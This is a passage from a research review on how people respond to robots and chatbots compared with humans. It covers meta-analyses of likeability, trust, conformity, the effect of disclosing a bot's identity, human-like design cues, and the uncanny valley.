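Agents were clearly less likeable than humans in studies where the two looked different (*g* = −0.54), but hardly less likeable where their appearance matched (−0.06). The pattern for competence was similar (−0.61 and −0.17). Making agents look human might therefore remove the disadvantage, but these results do not establish that it would.

Researchers did not randomly assign studies to use human and artificial partners that looked alike or different. They can easily give a chat partner the same profile picture whether participants think it is a person or a program, but they would struggle to make a metal robot look like the research assistant beside it. Studies with different-looking partners may therefore have used more physical robots and more face-to-face meetings. The competence gap was larger for physical agents (−0.67) than for virtual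 ones (−0.23), and larger face to face (−0.71) than through a computer (−0.28).

The task could also affect the likeability gap, which was −0.83 in games and −0.59 in service encounters. There was no reliable gap in teaching or ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested each of these features separately because they had too few studies to analyse them together. To show that appearance is the cause, an experiment would have to vary both the partner's looks and its supposed identity while keeping everything else the same.

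Studies that asked people to imagine a partner gave much worse results for agents than studies in which people interacted with one. People who read a description of an encounter rated the agent's relational qualities, such as empathy and attention to their needs, well below a human's (−0.71). In real-time interactions, the agent scored 0.08 higher than the human, a difference that was not significant. Participants who only read a description can base their ratings on little except their general opinion of machines. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, including what they measured, but surveys about hypothetical robots probably exaggerate how badly people would react to a competent one.

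### Generosity and strategy in games

Economic games help to separate concern for a partner from strategy. In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to the other, who has no say. A player who cares only about money will keep all of it, so any gift must have another motive, such as generosity or guilt. Zhou and colleagues found that people gave less to agents than to humans in prosocial tasks, including dictator games.

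The gap nearly disappears when the partner can respond. Choices in games where each player has to anticipate the other (strategic behaviour) differed by only −0.09 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.01), and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about 4 to 1. People seem to anticipate an artificial opponent's moves much as they would a human's, but feel less need to be generous to it.

Giving less money to a program may simply be sensible, since it has nothing to spend it on. *One size fits all?* instead uses the social mindfulness task, which measures a kindness that requires very little sacrifice. Participants choose an object before their partner does, for example from two blue pens and a red one. Taking a blue pen is the considerate choice, because it leaves the partner both colours to choose from. People were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers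 adapted the context and the objects. This result does not fully rule out the first explanation, because people may also doubt that a robot has preferences about anything. A better test would be a game in which a person receives the agent's winnings.

### Group pressure on adults and children

Most of this evidence concerns one partner at a time, but people also adjust their behaviour to groups. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet participants agreed with the actors on 32% of these trials.

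Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with 60 adults. A third answered alone, a third after three human actors and a third after three small humanoid robots. The actors and robots gave wrong answers on 12 of the 18 trials. On those 12 trials, the actors reduced the odds of a correct answer to about a fifth of the odds for people answering alone, and 83% of the mistakes matched the actors' answer. The robots had no reliable effect. The 95% interval runs from reducing the odds by about a third to more than doubling them, so the robots may have had some influence, but far less than the humans.

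Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 of them, about half alone and half with the robots. Those with the robots made more mistakes when the robots were wrong, and 74% of these mistakes matched the robots' answer. Excitement about the robots can't explain the extra mistakes, because the children did no worse when the robots were right.

Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human peers, because it is difficult to get several children to play along convincingly, so their study does not show that children treat robots as they treat other children. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. The adult participants may have found knee-high robots unconvincing as peers and might conform more to larger ones.

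The adult result and the zero average for social alignment measure different things, so they need not conflict. Zhou and colleagues covered only adults dealing with a single partner, and they counted taking advice as alignment. People take advice because it may be right, but in the line task everybody can see that the group is wrong, so the main reason to agree is to fit in. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* describes earlier research in which computers and robots matched humans as sources of information but not in making people want to fit in. An adult may well take a robot's advice about an unfamiliar city and still feel no embarrassment about disagreeing with the robot.

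### Changing only what people believe

The threshold model of social influence predicts that people will be influenced more by a partner they believe is human than by one they believe is a program, at least in their deliberate responses. Experiments can test this by changing only what participants believe about their partner.

*Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies in which participants believed that either a person or a computer controlled a virtual figure. Figures had more influence when participants believed a person controlled them. This supports the model's general prediction, but it does not test the model's distinction between deliberate and automatic responses, because the analysis combined opinions, emotions, task performance and bodily reactions into a single measure. If the belief strongly affected opinions but had no effect on reflexes, the combined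 average would still show a moderate effect.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, examined belief in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs might look like this, with the participant's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
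|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Participant defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but it can earn fewer over many rounds. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points, while ten rounds of defection earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Cooperating with a program can therefore make sense even for someone who does not care about the program.

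Participants played with either a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but only when participants thought the bots were human. Participants who knew their partner was a bot did not overcome their initial bias, even as the bot kept showing that it was willing to cooperate. Feeling less generous towards a machine cannot be the only reason, because they were giving up points they could have earned themselves. They may have doubted that a bot would respond to cooperation, and then had too few cooperative rounds to find out that it would.

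Disclosure had an even larger effect in a field experiment. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a voice chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a bot at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%.

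The bot's abilities were the same in both cases, so they do not explain the fall. But an unexpected sales call is an unusually harsh test. Many people look for a reason to hang up, and hearing "I am a bot" gives them one before the bot can say anything useful. Disclosing its identity later in the call had a smaller effect. The result is good evidence that belief can change behaviour, but it is not a good reason to expect an 80% fall when customers start a chat to ask for help.

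For a belief about the partner to make a difference, it also has to matter to the participant. It made little difference in Hechler and colleagues' gaze experiment, where nobody thought a person was waiting for a block. In the prisoner's dilemma and the sales calls, participants thought they were dealing with a particular person or program at that moment, and their choices affected them financially.

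### Customers who are sceptical but still buy

Marketing researchers have compared artificial and human agents more often than anyone else. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis first published online in 2025, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in customer service. The average correlation was −0.127, where a negative value means that customers responded less favourably to the artificial agent. That is equivalent to a *d* of about −0.26. The gap depended heavily on what the studies measured:

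| Customer response | Effect sizes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth of the agent | 66 | −0.23 |
| Perceived competence of the agent | 88 | −0.14 |
| Opinion of the agent, such as trust | 154 | −0.19 |
| Opinion of the firm, such as satisfaction | 272 | −0.07 |
| Intentions towards the firm | 169 | −0.12 |
| Behaviour towards the firm, such as buying | 24 | −0.01 |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of artificial agents but still choose them and buy from them as they would from humans. The averages fit that conclusion, but the evidence on buying is limited. Only 24 of the 943 effect sizes concern behaviour towards the firm, and their 95% interval runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.09, so purchases could have fallen by about as much as intentions did. As with subjective trust, finding no significant difference is not strong evidence that there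 is none.

The studies that measured behaviour were also different from those that measured opinions. About 70% of all the studies used written or otherwise imagined scenarios, which can only measure what people think or say they would do. Customers may be more forgiving in practice than in a questionnaire, or the behavioural studies may have used better agents and simpler tasks. Only an experiment that measured both could show that the same customers complain about a chatbot and then buy from it anyway. The average can also hide large differences between settings, as the sales calls show.

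Dealing with a machine is an advantage in some situations. Customers minded a bad outcome, such as a refused loan, less when it came from an artificial agent than the overall gap between artificial and human agents would suggest. Chatbots also did comparatively well when the topic was embarrassing, probably because people did not expect a program to judge them. Zhou and colleagues found that participants in contests and disputes were more satisfied with an artificial opponent than with a human one (*g* = 0.49), perhaps because losing to a program hurts less.

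Other people's presence can reverse this advantage. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) expanded the marketing data to 1,191 effect sizes and classified tasks by what could go wrong. Customers did not see artificial agents as less competent than humans when the risk was to their self-esteem, as in private tutoring. The disadvantage of artificial agents generally grew when bystanders could watch customers struggle, as at a hotel check-in, perhaps because bystanders might judge a customer's mistakes even if the machine does not.

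### How well the theories explain these results

The Computers Are Social Actors theory correctly predicts that people will rely on an agent and align with it about as much as with a human. This is weaker support than it seems, because relying on a competent partner makes sense whether or not one treats it as a social being, just as people rely on thermometers. More distinctively, the theory predicts that people will do things that serve no practical purpose with a machine, such as sparing its feelings, sharing money with it or giving in to a group of robots. Adults did these things much less with agents than with humans, or did not reliably do them at all.

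The threshold model fits the disclosure experiments better, since buying a product and choosing to cooperate are deliberate acts, and both depended on what people believed about their partner. However, deciding to rely on a partner is also deliberate, and there the average gap was close to zero. The model would need to explain why belief matters for generosity but hardly for reliance. Part of the reason may be that a generous act is meant to benefit the partner, so it matters whether the partner can benefit, while relying on a partner mainly requires that it can do the job.

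Dennett's intentional stance explains the contrast between strategy and generosity. A player can treat a program as a rational opponent, as with Dennett's chess computer, without believing that it has feelings or deserves a share of the money. The stance also explains how people can play against agents much as they play against humans, yet say when asked that agents are less capable of intentional action. But the stance is only a way of predicting behaviour, so it does not explain why people trusted a bot less in the prisoner's dilemma after seeing it cooperate.

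According to the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, reactions vary with the observer, particularly with loneliness and the wish to understand the agent. Ratings of agents varied greatly between studies, but Zhou and colleagues found no characteristic of the participants that reliably explained the variation. They could test only features such as average age, the share of women and the country where a study took place. These features cannot show whether lonely participants within a study warmed to a robot while others ignored it.

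## Experiments that make the same agent more or less human-like

Zhou and colleagues found that people liked agents about as much as humans when the two looked alike, but could not show that looks were the reason. A more direct test is to change one agent's face, voice or manner and keep everything else the same. Participants in such experiments usually notice the change and rate the more human-like version somewhat better. Whether they also trust it more depends a good deal on what the researchers changed and how they measured trust.

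### Human-like robots in 78 studies

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, people responded better to more human-like robots, but how much better depended on the type of response. The last column converts each *d* to the chance that someone with the more human-like robot scores higher than someone with the less human-like one.

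| Response | *d* | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All responses together | 0.50 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.73 (95% interval 0.22 to 1.24) | 70% (56% to 81%) |
| Social behaviour | 0.38 | 61% |

Roesler and colleagues found no reliable gain in task performance, empathy or perceived safety. The gain in trust looks large, but its interval is very wide, from 56% to 81%. Few designers would notice the benefit at the low end, while the high end would be one of the largest effects in this field.

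A human-like appearance alone reliably changed people's impressions of a robot, but not their attitudes or behaviour. Designers can also make a robot more human-like through its movements, its speech or the way they introduce it, so these may account for much of the gain in trust.

Human-like features helped consistently in robots for social uses, such as companionship, but not in robots for other kinds of work. This may be because a companion's manner is part of what it provides, whereas a robot arm doesn't need a face to lift boxes.

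### Faces, movement, voice and language

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, tried to rank the features that make a robot seem human. They ran two meta-analyses, one of 25 results on social presence (the feeling of being with a real social partner) and one of 44 results on trust. They counted chatbots and voice assistants as social robots. They left out behavioural measures of trust, so their results cover only what people report.

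They give their results as correlations, *r*. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to *d* as follows:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Xu and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.14 to 0.17 between human-like cues and trust, or a *d* of about 0.28 to 0.35. That is less than half of Roesler and colleagues' 0.73, though still inside their interval. Xu and colleagues give a range because some researchers had reported only that a result was "not significant". They counted those results as zero to get the lower figure and left them out to get the upper one, which is therefore probably too high.

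| Cue | Social presence, *r* | Number of results | Trust, *r* | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.07 to 0.08 | 4 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 13 |
| Voice | 0.16 | 7 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Language | 0.12 | 5 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Movement | 0.24 to 0.30 | 4 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 8 |
| Face | 0.69 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that faces and movement are the most powerful cues. For trust, however, the data do not clearly show that either has a stronger effect than language. For social presence, the figure of 0.69 comes from a single experiment with 24 people, which compared a robot arm with and without eye gaze. The same article, by Terzioğlu and colleagues, supplied three of the four results on movement. The fourth, from a larger experiment with 110 people, was close to zero (0.03). These results are a weak basis for ranking cues on robots in general.

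Movement may also affect some impressions more than others. Mara, Appel and Gnambs pooled 49 studies and found that people rated moving robots as more human-like than still ones, but not necessarily as more likeable.

The small average for appearance and social presence includes two large results in opposite directions. In an experiment by Barco and colleagues, a human-shaped robot produced much more social presence than animal-shaped ones (0.64). In Lee and Nass's experiment, a stick figure produced less social presence than a text box (−0.39). Xu and colleagues counted the stick figure as more human-like, which is debatable because a text box can pass for a person typing.

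Some of the apparent benefit of human-like language for trust may come from competence. One of the seven results behind the figure for language and trust compared a robot that made mistakes with one that did not, and people trusted the faultless robot more (0.33). In the same article, warm language had a smaller effect (0.15).

### The same voices from a speaker and a robot

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, varied an agent's body and voice separately. They recruited 800 people, each of whom watched a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or Epi, a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. It used one of four voices:

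- an ordinary human voice
- a modern AI-generated voice
- an older, plainly artificial text-to-speech voice
- a human voice that the researchers had distorted to sound robotic

Otto used the same words in every version and always did its job successfully. Participants rated how human-like it was and answered two sets of questions about trust. The first set was about Otto's competence, benevolence and integrity, as if it were a person, and the second was about its functionality, helpfulness and reliability, as if it were a tool.

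Haresamudram and colleagues dropped the distorted voice from their main analysis because 32 participants volunteered that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the published test statistics, of how much of the variation in ratings the body and the remaining three voices explained.

| | Human-likeness | Trust as in a person | Trust as in a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
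| Body | 1% | Less than 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Voice | 13% | 0.4% | 1% |

The voice clearly affected how human Otto seemed but had little effect on how much people trusted Otto. Its effect on trust in Otto as a tool narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051), so a small effect remains possible.

Comparing the speaker with the robot can't show whether a body that made Otto seem more human would increase trust, because the robot's body did not have that effect. Participants rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot, the reverse of what Haresamudram and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a humanoid body raises expectations that the robot then fails to meet.

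There was also little room for trust to rise. In six of the eight versions, the typical trust score was already 6 out of 7, probably because participants had just watched Otto do everything right. Haresamudram and colleagues take the equal trust across versions as support for Computers Are Social Actors, since even the speaker gave enough social cues. But they also point out that people may have judged Otto only on whether it completed the task. If so, equal trust would not show that people treated Otto as a social being.

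### Eye shape and the trust game

Haresamudram's participants watched somebody else use the agent and had nothing to lose by saying they trusted it. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, combined ratings with a trust game, in which a player receives tokens and can pass any number to a partner. The tokens passed on multiply, typically by three or four, and the partner decides how many to return. Passing on more tokens can bring a larger return, but the player also loses more if the partner is selfish.

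The partner was Furhat, a robot head whose face is projected onto a mask from behind. This let the researchers change the face within seconds while the head stayed the same. They expected people to trust a "babyface", because earlier research had found that people trust adults more if they have large eyes, round faces and thin eyebrows. They made eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield sat in front of the robot, rated each face on five statements about trust and chose how many tokens to give it.

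Round eyes increased trust on both measures. The table gives average ratings on the seven-point scale, combining thick and thin eyebrows.

| | Large eyes | Small eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Round eyes | 4.15 | 4.47 |
| Narrow eyes | 3.94 | 3.56 |

On average, round eyes raised the rating by 0.56 points, or about half a standard deviation. Eye size made almost no difference overall, but large eyes raised the rating when they were narrow and lowered it when they were round. This pattern did not appear in the game. Faces with thin eyebrows also scored slightly higher, but the difference was not quite significant.

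Barrow and Moore suggest that small round eyes suited the face's proportions better. Participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", so large eyes may have failed to increase trust because of how the software stretched them. A better-drawn babyface might have been trusted more.

The ratings were consistent with the results of the game, but the design made this more likely. Each person saw all eight faces in a row, with nothing else changing, and both rated each face and chose how many tokens to give it. Someone who has just called a face suspicious may feel obliged to give it fewer tokens. The stakes were also low, since the only reward was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers, and nobody learned how many tokens the robot returned. The experiment provides good evidence that eye shape affects first impressions, but little evidence about how long the effect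 lasts once a robot starts to prove reliable or unreliable.

Any trust that round eyes add is also uncalibrated, because people can't predict what a robot will do with their tokens from the shape of its eyes.

### Explanations that people expect from a household robot

Appearance can also affect what people assume about a robot's mind. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 for human-likeness in a database of robot pictures. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97.

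The survey described each robot as an autonomous household helper and listed ten things the robot had done, such as recommending a popular café. Participants wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied human mental capacities.

| Robot | Answers implying mental capacities | People's descriptions of the robot as eerie |
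|---|---|---|
| Human Support Robot | 64% | 3 |
| Nao | 72% | 3 |
| Nadine | 74% | 14 |

The percentage rose with human-likeness, but most of the increase was between the Human Support Robot and Nao. Even the robot with a gripper got mostly mental explanations. Almost all of them concerned perceiving, wanting or thinking. Only four answers in the whole study mentioned a feeling, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

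These percentages depend on a generous definition of a mental explanation. "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived it, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it gave a goal. Answers that mentioned sensors or scanning did not count, although they might describe the same event. Participants used this technical language most often for the Human Support Robot, so some of the difference between the robots comes from people's choice of words.

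The results seem to conflict with the iCub photo stories, where people choosing between mechanical and mental descriptions slightly favoured the mechanical ones. Kopecka and Such suggest that people attribute a mind to a robot spontaneously but hesitate when a question draws attention to it. A simpler reading, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is that naming a goal is just the quickest way to explain what a household helper did.

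The study was exploratory, and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the large number of correlations they tested. They also used only one robot at each level of human-likeness, so they can't separate the effect of human-likeness from that of other differences between the robots. For example, Nadine was the only robot that people described as female. They suggest applying their findings by having very human-like robots give less human-sounding explanations when people might otherwise overestimate what the robots can perceive or understand.

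### Chatbots can encourage conversation without increasing trust

A text chatbot has fewer ways to seem human, but designers can give it a name, a picture or a chatty style. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) pooled 800 effect sizes from 142 papers with 41,642 participants. People responded somewhat more favourably to more human-like chatbots (*g* = 0.36, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.44). This means there is a 60% chance that someone using the more human-like chatbot responds more favourably than someone using the less human-like one.

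The interval is narrow because there were so many studies, but the average combines attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour. Klein found that the size of the benefit varied with the response measured and the circumstances. Designers therefore can't assume that the gain of 0.36 applies to whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these responses in the same people. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. In ratings afterwards, 75% called the chatbot at least somewhat conscious. But when an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned the flow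 of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Ratings of consciousness may therefore reflect the questionnaire more than what people notice in a chat.

The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot for another 2,400 people in six countries. They varied two groups of features:

- **Design:** The human-like version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other version had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style.
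- **Sociability:** The human-like version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

All participants knew they were talking to an AI system. Human-like design (a name and an informal style) raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, a warm, sociable manner raised them by 0.18, and the two together raised them by 0.39. The combined effect was about the sum of the separate effects, so there was no sign that either strengthened the other.

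People wrote more to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one (*d* = 0.25), but did not trust it more in a trust game with real incentives (*d* = 0.002, 95% interval roughly −0.11 to 0.12). Bayes factors for the comparisons between versions favoured no difference, with ratios from 12:1 to 35:1.

The greater engagement may come from people matching the length of the chatbot's messages rather than from enjoyment, a possibility Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recognise. The human-like versions wrote longer messages without being instructed to. A test that held the chatbot's message length constant would show how much of the gain remains.

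The trust game may also miss the kind of trust that matters with a chatbot. It measures whether people expect a partner to share points fairly, but someone could doubt that a chatbot would do so and still follow its advice about a medicine. A few minutes of talk about food also gave people little reason to change their minds about the chatbot's reliability. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a friendly style makes people trust a chatbot in every respect, but it does not show that the style is harmless when a chatbot gives medical or financial advice.

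### Warmth and competence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people's opinions of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Warmer language models seemed more human, with most of the gain between minimal and medium warmth, but competence had no significant effect on how human they seemed. Both sharing a person's feelings and understanding them also made the models seem more human.

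Warmth can therefore make an agent seem more human without giving people any new reason to think it is competent. If a task depends mainly on competence, we should expect warmth to change trust little. This would explain why Otto's voice hardly affected trust when every version had booked the holiday successfully.

The best balance of warmth and competence may depend on how human the agent already seems. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how design affects trust. In one of these, warmth increased trust more than competence did when a chatbot was human-like, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like. A friendly greeting may suit an assistant with a name and a face, while a plain diagnostic program may do better to show that it is accurate. A designer who adds warmth to a machine-like system could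 easily blame human-likeness for a problem caused by the mismatch between the warm manner and the machine-like design.

The other experiments on human-likeness in the review had weak or mixed results. A mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. Human-like explanations did not raise trust compared with other explanations, even though Kopecka and Such found that people expect robots to explain themselves in human terms. In another experiment, presenting an AI system as more human made people more willing to accept its advice, but this effect appeared only when the analysis took account of how competent they thought the system was.

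The exception was a study of people who already used a virtual assistant. Those who saw it as more human also trusted its integrity more. The study did not change the assistant, so it can't show that seeming human caused the trust. People who trust an assistant may come to see it as more human, or people who generally view technology positively may rate it highly on both.

The results are harder to reconcile because the studies measure trust differently. Abramson and colleagues found that 24 of the 33 studies relied entirely on questionnaires and only two relied entirely on behaviour. Twelve never defined trust. An experiment that measures whether people think an agent is well-meaning will probably find a larger benefit from warmth than one that measures whether they act on its advice, even if both measures are called "trust".

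*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, a paper on medical chatbots, describes earlier experiments in which empathetic replies made a chatbot seem warmer and increased trust in it, though it also mattered whether the empathy seemed authentic. Qin et al. (2025) pooled studies of communication skills in health chatbots and found that these skills improved users' opinions and psychological outcomes, but too few studies had measured health itself to support a firm conclusion about it.

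### Differences between countries and individuals

The same chatbot seemed more human in some countries than in others. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave it an average of 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This gap of 0.69 is larger than the 0.39 difference the researchers later achieved by redesigning the chatbot. Some of the gap may arise because people in some countries use the upper end of rating scales more readily.

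The effects of redesigning the chatbot also seemed to vary by country. The redesign clearly raised human-likeness ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but the gains in Egypt, India and Japan were not significant. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like versions and were more inclined to see them as friends. Japanese participants reported less trust and less desire to use AI again when the chatbot had the human-like design without the extra warmth.

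Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence on the overall averages. They had only about 100 people for each version in each country, and they compared three human-like versions with the basic one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five of these would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance alone. A significant result in Brazil and a non-significant one in Egypt do not show that the two countries differ, because the Egyptian estimate may just be less precise. To confirm that culture matters, researchers would have to predict the Brazilian and Japanese results in advance of a new study.

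The Japanese result seems to conflict with another meta-analysis, *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026). It pooled correlations from 40 publications and found that the link between seeing a chatbot as human-like and trusting it was stronger in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and weaker in more individualistic countries. The findings could both be true if Japanese users trust a chatbot more when they see it as human-like, but a name and a chatty style don't make it seem human to them. Gupta and Chauhan's correlations also can't show whether making a chatbot more human-like would increase trust in Eastern or Western cultures.

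Age had a modest effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Ratings rose with age until about 50 and then fell. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did frequent and infrequent users of AI.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that human-like cues increased women's trust in robots more than men's. They compared studies with more women to studies with more men, and these may also have used different robots or tasks. They also found that the effect on trust was smaller in university samples and larger when the robot was physically present. If students are less responsive, experiments that recruit on campus, such as Barrow and Moore's, may underestimate how much a robot's face affects other people.

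## Almost-human appearance and the uncanny valley

On average, human-like cues somewhat improve people's responses to robots and chatbots, but most of the agents tested were obviously artificial. The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and people find them eerie.

### Mori's curve

The idea comes from Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, whose 1970 essay appeared in an authorised English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (2012). Mori drew a graph with human-likeness on the horizontal axis and affinity, roughly a feeling of warmth or familiarity, on the vertical axis. An industrial robot arm is near the origin because it barely looks human and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first hill. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the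 valley, where affinity is negative. It looks real at first, but someone who shakes it and finds it cold and limp gets a shock. The curve then climbs to a second, higher peak for a healthy person.

Mori thought that movement made the peaks higher and the valley deeper. People warm slightly to a robot arm when its gripper moves like a hand, but a prosthetic hand becomes eerier when it moves. Mori also described a robot with 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka. When it smiled at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy.

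Mori did not base the uncanny valley on data. He told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, that it was "my intuition" and that he had meant it as advice to designers to stop at the first peak, before the valley, not as a scientific statement. He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and no robots that looked human existed when he proposed the idea in 1970.

The prosthetic hand also differs from what most researchers have tested since. It is eerie because people mistake it for a real hand and then find out that it isn't, whereas people who rate pictures of robots can usually see straight away that they are looking at a machine.

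### What a fair test needs

Comparing one android with one mechanical robot can show which people prefer, but it can't reveal a valley, because two points always fit a straight line. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) bring together stricter criteria from earlier reviews. The agents should range from mechanical to human, with at least three levels and preferably five or more. Participants should rate how human-like each agent looks, so that researchers don't have to guess. The study should also measure eeriness itself, since people can dislike a robot because it is ugly or dull. The dip should appear in the more human half of the scale. Zombies and corpses, which Mori included in his graph, make poor test cases because they are disturbing for other reasons.

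Faces midway between robot and human are the hardest to produce. Many researchers morph a picture of a robot into a picture of a person, but the blends can have half-transparent features that would look eerie on any face. Photographs of real robots avoid this problem, but they differ in expression, lighting and angle.

### Robot faces from mechanical to human

Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, collected photographs of 80 real robot faces, from completely mechanical to nearly indistinguishable from a person. As the faces became more human-like, people liked them more, then sharply less, then more again. They found a similar dip with six digitally composed faces that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked.

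*Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, measured the curve more precisely. It used 182 front-facing faces with neutral expressions, 122 of robots and 60 of people. The 358 participants, at six universities in four countries, rated how human-like each face looked, sorted the faces into robots and humans, and rated how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with each one. They did these tasks about a week apart so that their answers in one would not influence the next. Both rating scales ran from −100 to 100.

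| Point on the curve | Human-likeness | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Half of participants say "human" | 42.5 | not reported |
| Second peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

The valley is deep, but it lies closer to the mechanical end of the scale than Mori drew it. The least-liked faces were about 38% of the way from mechanical to human, and participants almost always classed them as robots, so "almost human" describes them poorly. On a strict reading of the criteria, this valley, one of the most precisely measured, would not count as uncanny because its lowest point is not in the more human half of the scale.

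The first peak was also lower than Mori expected. People mildly disliked even the faces at this peak, so a plainly mechanical face may avoid eeriness without being appealing.

### Why two meta-analyses seem to disagree

*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large average effect (*g* = 1.01, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.22). At that size, a randomly chosen reaction to an uncanny figure would be worse than one to a comparison figure about 76% of the time. Small studies tended to report larger effects. Excluding roughly the least precise quarter of the results lowered *g* to 0.68, which reduces the 76% to about 68%.

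These averages combine both sides of the valley. The climb on the human side (1.34) was about twice as large as the drop on the non-human side (0.64). People might prefer real humans to androids even if there were no valley, so the drop is the better test of Mori's idea. The drop is still a fair-sized effect, but it may be an overestimate because 26 of the 98 studies that met the other criteria did not report enough information to calculate an effect size, mainly where their results were not significant.

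The measured effect also depends on the pictures used. Distorted faces produced the largest average effect (1.46), but a face with misplaced features differs from an almost-human one. Researchers who morphed between very similar faces, such as a person and a matching avatar, tended to find no valley, perhaps because all the pictures were already too humanlike to fall within it. Only three studies compared different robots or characters in standardised pictures, and their combined estimate was 0.82, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.77.

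*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated real robots using the same questionnaire. Liking rose with human-likeness at low to medium levels and then levelled off, with no sign of a drop. But hardly any robots averaged above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, and a third of the ratings were of Nao, so the data can't confirm or rule out a drop for more human-like robots. Contrary to Mori's prediction, movement did not change the shape of the curve, although only 19 of the 131 evaluations were of robots that stayed still.

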